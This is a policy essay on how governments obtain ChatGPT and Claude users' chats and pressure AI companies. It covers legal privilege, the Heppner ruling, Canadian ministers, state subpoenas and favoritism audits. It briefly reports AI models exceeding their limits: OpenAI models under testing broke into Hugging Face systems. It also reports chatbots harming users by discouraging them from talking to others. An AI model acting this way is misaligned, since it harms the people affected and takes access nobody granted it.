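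The researchers also asked participants to rank six responses to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. They converted the rankings to a score from −3 to +3, where positive scores indicate a preference for crisis resources or a handoff to a person over continuing the conversation. The score averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. Participants were divided over immediately connecting the user to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

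These results suggest that a prominent warning about possible staff or police involvement could silence some people at high risk, if they confide in a chatbot because they expect no consequences. OpenAI's referral policy covers threats to others, not suicide, but a frightened user may not know the difference. Still, the survey didn't test such a warning. Participants also rated transparency about the limits of privacy as very important, and it would be hard to defend hiding the rules from users to keep them talking.

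Users who avoid a conversation with a chatbot don't always miss out on help, either. Three-quarters of the participants often found their chats helpful or relieving, but 54% had experienced at least one harmful behavior, such as the AI discouraging them from talking to other people. Those with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others but more harm. To show that users are worse off when they don't confide in a chatbot, a study would have to follow what they did instead, since some might call a friend and others might tell nobody.

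### Sam Altman's proposal

The best-known proposal for protecting candor is a legal privilege, a rule that lets someone keep certain communications out of legal proceedings. Altman argued for one in a July 2025 interview. He said that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach without the legal protection that covers what they tell a real therapist, doctor or lawyer. Quartz quotes him as wanting "the same concept of privacy" for conversations with AI as for those with a therapist.

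*Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) is a precedent for basing a privilege on candor. The US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts because effective treatment depends on patients talking freely. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, asked how likely it was that fear of a later lawsuit would deter anyone from seeking therapy or being truthful in it. The available studies don't answer that question for chatbots. Altman also had an interest in the outcome, since OpenAI was then fighting a court order to preserve its users' chats.

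### *United States v. Heppner* and the contrary rulings

Courts have had to apply existing privileges in the meantime. Bradley Heppner, the executive charged with fraud, used Claude to work on his defense after receiving a grand jury subpoena, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that he had put their advice into Claude, prepared the documents to talk to them, and later sent them copies.

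Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege in February 2026. The privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, kept confidential, and made for the purpose of legal advice. Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI* explains that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these three conditions and probably all of them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to third parties, including the authorities. Rakoff also refused protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation, because Heppner had acted without direction from his lawyers.

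According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the ruling leaves several questions open, including whether privilege would apply if a lawyer told the client to use the tool, if the tool were not public, or if the provider had a different privacy policy. A provider's promises could therefore affect whether its users can claim privilege. Buying a business account may not be enough to protect them, since Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning extends to some enterprise services.

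Two other courts have protected chats. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan shielded a litigant's use of ChatGPT as work product. The litigant was preparing the case without a lawyer, so the decision conflicts with *Heppner* less than it first seems to. In June, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that a Texas court had held, in a commercial dispute, that a privilege covered a consultation with ChatGPT (Gil, 2026). Trial court decisions like these don't bind other courts, so users can't rely on them.

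Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that Rakoff's decision is flawed and threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. They point out that, under its reasoning, a defendant who used an AI translator could lose attorney-client privilege. This is a strong criticism of the decision's reasoning about confidentiality, because lawyers and clients already send privileged messages through email companies. It is less persuasive when someone asks Claude for legal strategy without involving a lawyer.

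### How a privilege differs from a warrant requirement

A warrant requirement would not achieve what Altman wants. In Heppner's case, the FBI had a warrant, and prosecutors could still use the chats.

| | Warrant requirement | Privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | The government | Anyone who seeks the chat as evidence, including private litigants |
| How to overcome it | Show a judge probable cause | Show that the user waived it or that an exception applies |
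| Chats on the user's own phone | Police can read them with a warrant or the user's consent | The user can still object to their use in court |
| The provider's own monitoring | Unaffected | Largely unaffected, unless the law adds a duty of confidentiality |

A privilege would help most in civil cases, where no warrant requirement applies. It would offer little protection against a referral, because officers could still visit a user's home even if a court later excluded the chat. Because so few users know the present rules, neither reform would make them much more candid unless providers told them about it.

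### Objections to a privilege

A privilege for every AI conversation would go much further than the existing ones for therapy and legal advice, because it would cover everything people ask a chatbot, including recipes, divorce and how to hide a crime. Therapists and lawyers have licenses, professional duties and regulators who can end their careers, and chatbots don't. The existing privileges also have exceptions, such as for advice that a client seeks from a lawyer in order to commit a crime.

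That exception wouldn't cover questions about a past crime. Under a full privilege, the Missouri student Ryan Schaefer could have kept his chat about the damaged cars out of court, even though no professional was helping him. Some people would accept that result, as they do for clients who confess to lawyers, but lawmakers should recognize how much evidence they would give up.

The comparison with therapists could also be inconvenient for OpenAI. British Columbia's lawsuit already tries to hold the company to a therapist's duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI will have difficulty explaining why it shouldn't have such responsibilities if it wants a therapist's confidentiality.

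A privilege could protect the provider more than its users. OpenAI, for example, tried to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats in lawsuits against the company. A privilege normally belongs to the client or patient, so a law should prevent a company from using it to withhold evidence of its own conduct.

A narrower rule would avoid many of these problems. Legislators could protect chats that a person has at the direction of a lawyer or clinician, and perhaps chats with specialized services that accept a duty of confidentiality, with exceptions for planned crimes and serious threats. The government would need a warrant to obtain other conversations. The best argument for a broader privilege is that this one wouldn't cover people who turn to ChatGPT because they can't afford a professional.

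## Judging how much power data demands give governments over AI companies

Governments can also press a provider to monitor its users more closely, keep their chats longer or call the police sooner. Here, leverage means a government's ability to change a provider's conduct beyond the single disclosure the government is seeking. For example, ministers have leverage if they get OpenAI to change how it reports every user in their country. Police who obtain one suspect's chats with a warrant have not shown leverage, because OpenAI is only obeying the law.

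It is hard to prove that a government caused such a change. After a scandal, a company usually faces pressure from ministers, reporters and plaintiffs at the same time, and it may already have been planning the change that ministers later ask for.

| Instrument | What the company stands to lose | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Individual demands | Penalties for ignoring valid legal process | Geofence warrants to Google |
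| Investigative subpoenas | A court order or a lawsuit if it doesn't cooperate | State attorneys general and OpenAI |
| Threatened legislation | Freedom to set its own rules | Canada and OpenAI |
| Licensing and market access | Customers in that market | South Korea and DeepSeek |
| Government contracts | Revenue and official approval | The US Defense Department and Anthropic |
| Lawsuits by a government | Damages, and control of its logs | British Columbia and OpenAI |

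A single demand gives an agency very little leverage. The Maine warrant, for example, does not appear to have changed any OpenAI policy. Many demands can have more effect, as Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests. Google first built a procedure for answering them and later moved the data to where it could no longer access it. Police pressure probably contributed to both changes, but the second left investigators worse off.

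### Canada summons OpenAI

The best-documented case of leverage over a chatbot company began after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. They wanted OpenAI to report dangerous users to the police sooner, not to hand over anyone's chats. Canadian privacy law permits such reports but does not require them.

The meeting took place on February 24, 2026. The next day, Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes itself if they did not come "very quickly", according to Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026). OpenAI sent its letter of commitments on February 26. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, complained that it lacked "a detailed plan", according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He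 held a video call with Sam Altman on March 4.

| Commitment | When it became public | Did the ministers cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for referring users to police | February 24–26 | Probably not; OpenAI says it made the change months earlier |
| A direct contact for Canadian police | February 26 | Very likely |
| Better detection of banned users who return | February 26 | Unclear; OpenAI had just found the shooter's second account |
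| Directing users in distress to local help | February 26 | Possibly |
| Review of cases flagged under the old criteria | March 4 | Probably, at least in part |

The evidence is strongest for the police contact, because O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set it up "per the request of the Ministers". It is less clear for the review of old cases. In a statement published in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, Solomon said he had asked OpenAI to apply its new standard retroactively and that Altman "confirmed they are undertaking" the review. OpenAI may have started the review before he asked.

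The review is the most consequential item for users because it could lead OpenAI to give police information about people whose accounts it had banned and whose chats it had decided not to report. The ministers obtained the review in eight days without a new law or a court order.

The shooting, the press coverage and the prospect of lawsuits gave OpenAI other reasons to act. But these pressures do not easily explain why it chose measures specific to Canada or announced them two days after the meeting. The ministers seem to have influenced the timing and the details, but had much less influence over the referral criteria, the main thing they had come to discuss.

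The ministers had a harder time checking that OpenAI kept its promises. Solomon wanted the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine the company's safety protocols. He first said the institute had access to all of them, but later that month said the process was not finished, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* reports that he had told the company to protect children "or the hammer comes down". He later warned that "hard cases make bad laws". Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, did not include a duty to report users to the police.

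Taylor Owen, who sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, objects to using the threat of a law to make companies regulate themselves. He told Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, that regulation should "ensure compliance, not ... incentivize it". David Eby, British Columbia's premier, argued that companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. Owen's objection is also persuasive because Parliament would have to debate a reporting law and users could challenge it in court, but users have no obvious way to challenge a promise a company makes to a minister.

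### What the state subpoenas asked for

In the United States, most of the pressure on OpenAI in 2026 came from state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law and in some states also prosecute crimes. They can use investigative subpoenas to collect evidence before deciding whether to sue.

| State | Date | What it sought from OpenAI | User conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | April | Policies and training materials on threats and police cooperation, organization charts, staff lists, public statements | No |
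| A coalition of states | June | Documents on advertising, engagement, consumer and health data, minors, seniors, sycophancy and company policies | None mentioned in the reported list |
| Alabama | August | Records of a July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, and of similar incidents | None requested by name, but some could be included |
| California | September | Information about incidents involving OpenAI and its models | None mentioned in the state's summary |

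The known requests therefore concern company records, although only Florida and Alabama have published itemized lists. The Florida Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that prosecutors had already reviewed the chats of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told WPTV that soon after the attack it identified an account it believed was his, and that it volunteered the information to police. Florida was using the subpoena to investigate whether OpenAI itself had committed a crime.

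Alabama's subpoena shows how a demand for company records can still affect users. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains 16 requests, mostly about the July incident in which models OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But one request covers all documents about any other incident in which "any OpenAI model or agent" gained unauthorized access to a computer. If a customer had used an OpenAI agent to hack someone, that request would seem to cover the log of the session. Alabama also told OpenAI not to destroy anything that might be relevant, so the company may have to keep such logs past their normal deletion date.

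OpenAI would have good grounds to withhold users' chats from a state that had only a subpoena, because its policy requires a warrant for content. The company should tell the state early how it interprets a broad request like Alabama's, and agree in writing to remove users' conversations or identities.

It is hard to find a change in OpenAI's conduct that these subpoenas caused. The coalition served its subpoena days after OpenAI filed to go public, and OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). The timing probably increased the pressure, since investors dislike unresolved investigations. The coalition's size is less certain. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) counts 42 states, but the Associated Press reported only "several".

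California's experience suggests that a subpoena may not even produce the records. The state announced a formal investigation in August. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI had provided little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet tested the state's account.

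Bonta seemed to have more influence a year earlier, when he talked to Altman about the safety of children who use ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done. But OpenAI had acted after a family sued, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their teenager to suicide, so the family's lawyers may deserve more of the credit. Bonta's office was also reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business at the time, so the company had a reason to keep him satisfied.

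Florida's investigation could eventually affect users more than the others, because a company that fears prosecution for what a user did has a reason to report more users to the police. The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on reporting "possible past, present, or future crime", and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that if ChatGPT were a person it would face murder charges. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police before the subpoena arrived, so Florida cannot have caused that change. In June the state also filed a civil suit seeking damages and an end to practices it calls deceptive.

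### British Columbia goes to court

A government that sues a provider can seek the same evidence as any other plaintiff. The evidence must be relevant to the case, but the government doesn't have to show probable cause, as police would to get a warrant.

British Columbia sued in California after OpenAI refused to give it the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, as Weichel reported. The province then joined the families in opposing OpenAI's attempt to keep the chats sealed, and Judge Corley ordered most of them released. By then the plaintiffs had proposed specific redactions, so their lawyers had evidently seen the chats.

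Being a government probably contributed little to the province's apparent gain. Survivors and families were also suing and would have had the same reasons to oppose secrecy. The Canadian Press also reported that Mother Jones magazine had already published some of the conversations, which Corley treated as a reason not to seal everything. The province's opposition did weaken one of OpenAI's arguments, because the company had cited the province's own privacy law.

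Releasing one dead user's chats also gives the province only information. The province will have leverage if it wins its claim that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, because every chatbot company with users in that court's jurisdiction would then have to reconsider when it reports people. The province is still dissatisfied with OpenAI. In a statement on the families' new claims, B.C. government (2026) said it was "deeply disappointed" and accused the company of making "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm.

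Future cases could involve many more users. In the New York Times litigation, Magistrate Judge Wang refused in December 2025 to reconsider her order that OpenAI hand over 20 million chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A state that sues OpenAI over harm to its residents could ask for a similar sample. Unlike a newspaper, a state has police and prosecutors who might want to read it. A judge who orders such a disclosure should therefore forbid the state's lawyers from passing the chats to investigators, who could otherwise get them without a warrant.

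### Contracts and market access

In early 2026, the US Defense Department used a contract to pressure Anthropic. The company would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the government can legally buy detailed data about people's movements and browsing, and that AI could combine this into a picture of almost anyone's life. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

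Anthropic kept its restrictions, although it lost business because of the department's pressure. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The department had asked Anthropic to change the terms for using its model, not to hand over users' chats. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately, so the government could still get a similar tool.

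Governments may have more power over AI companies through control of market access than through data demands. ABC News reported that the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic in June to shut off two of its models to users abroad. No evidence connects that order with a demand for user data, but a company that depends on government permission to offer its models abroad has more to lose from refusing such a demand.

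South Korea is a clearer example of market access changing how a chatbot company treats data. Its regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended in February 2025 while it examined the company's practices. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to ByteDance's affiliate, and the app returned to stores that April. It is hard to tell whether the regulator's findings or the lost downloads caused the change, but both came from the government, which in this case used its leverage to protect users' privacy.

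### What companies can do in return

**Control over storage** is companies' most effective leverage against governments. Pfefferkorn quotes Jackie O'Neil, a Harvard law student who wrote about geofence warrants in 2025 and argues that technology companies have "ultimate control" over whether such warrants work, because police cannot compel them to keep or organize their data. O'Neil is broadly right about Google's location histories but overstates the point as a general rule. The court in the New York Times case compelled OpenAI to keep chats it would have deleted, and Britain has ordered Apple to maintain a technical capability.

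**Litigation** can delay a government and sometimes stop it. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI went to court in British Columbia in October 2026 to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked the California court to send the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to Canada, arguing that much of the evidence lies beyond a California court's reach, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). A company can reasonably make both arguments, but together they show how a multinational provider can contest each government's power separately. OpenAI was also protecting itself in these cases, so they are weak evidence of how hard it would fight for an ordinary user.

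Publicity has a mixed record as a defense against data demands. DHS withdrew several demands after court challenges made them public, but OpenAI's public campaign against the New York Times's demand for chats did not persuade the judge. Publicity seems more likely to sway an agency that wants to avoid attention than a court that has already heard both sides. Companies also cannot publicize a demand covered by a nondisclosure order.

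Relocating is slow and expensive for a large company, but Proton, a smaller provider, has tried it. When it launched its chatbot Lumo in July 2025, it announced that it was moving most of its servers out of Switzerland because of proposed surveillance rules, starting with Lumo's. OpenAI and Anthropic could open more foreign offices, but they could hardly escape American demands while they remained American companies. Withdrawing a product from one country, as Apple did in Britain, is more practical, but it leaves users there with less protection.

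Users can reward a company for resisting. Pfefferkorn points to a surge in downloads of Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, but gives no figures. The surge was probably real, since Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps at the end of February. It is much less clear that concern about surveillance caused it. The dispute gave Anthropic a great deal of free publicity, some people were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement, and Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month.

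A chart position also measures downloads over a short period, not how many people keep using the app. ChatGPT still had a much larger share of the market in late May. Showing that users will defend their privacy this way would require retention figures and a survey asking new customers why they switched. The downloads may have made refusing the department less damaging, but there is no sign that they changed the department's position.

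### Whether large providers protect users better

Pfefferkorn expects the major AI companies to become "very powerful evidence intermediaries" between the police and a large part of the population. Whether that is good for users depends on how the companies behave.

The optimistic view is that large providers are better placed to resist government demands because they can afford specialist lawyers, deal with the same agencies repeatedly and have reputations to protect. A small company would have struggled to write Google's thousands of objections to geofence warrants, let alone take them to court, and a six-person start-up might comply with any official-looking letter. Pfefferkorn says many lawyers at AI companies used to work at Google, so they may have learned from its experience.

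The pessimistic view is that concentration gives a government fewer companies to persuade. Canada's ministers had to summon only one company to change how police would learn about ChatGPT users across the country. A reverse search or an intelligence directive is also much more useful when one company stores conversations from hundreds of millions of people. If the same users were spread across 500 providers, police would often have to find out which one a suspect used before they could request data. A government can also threaten a large company's contracts, share sales and access to foreign markets.

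A company's size alone doesn't determine how well it protects users from government demands. Reddit resisted DHS's subpoenas, while T-Mobile, a far larger company, complied with a demand the same day. Large companies also protect users voluntarily, so new managers could stop doing it, while the database would remain available to every later government. On balance, a big legal department seems a poor substitute for storing less data. Large providers protect users best when they have both a big legal department and less stored data.

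Researchers could test both views by comparing how often large and small providers reject, narrow or challenge similar demands, if the companies published those outcomes.

### What political favoritism would look like

A provider shows political favoritism in compliance when it treats similar demands differently because of who is in power or whom the demands target. A high disclosure rate for one government would not prove favoritism, since that government may send better warrants or investigate more serious crimes.

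Good evidence would come from comparing a company's responses to agencies under different political control when the legal process, type of data and suspected offense are the same. Suppose a company received 50 comparable subpoenas from agencies run by one party and 50 from agencies run by another, and answered 40 of the first group and 30 of the second. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With ten requests from each side, the same percentages would be very weak evidence. An auditor could also check how quickly the company responded, whether it told the user, and whether its decisions changed after an election or a new government contract. Internal messages that mentioned politics as a reason would be stronger evidence than any statistical gap.

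Emergency disclosures and referrals deserve the closest attention because the company has the most discretion over them. An auditor could remove names and political details from a sample of flagged chats, ask independent reviewers which ones met the company's criteria, and compare their answers with what the company did.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has favored a political party or government in this way, but this is only mildly reassuring because their transparency reports are too coarse to reveal such favoritism. Differences in treatment also don't always suggest politics. OpenAI was more forthcoming with the Canadian police than with British Columbia, and the obvious explanation is that the police were investigating a crime while the province was preparing to sue.

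DHS's subpoenas about its critics are evidence that the government is choosing targets for political reasons. A provider could answer every such subpoena under a neutral policy and still help the government pursue its opponents. Auditors should therefore examine whom agencies ask about as well as how the company responds.
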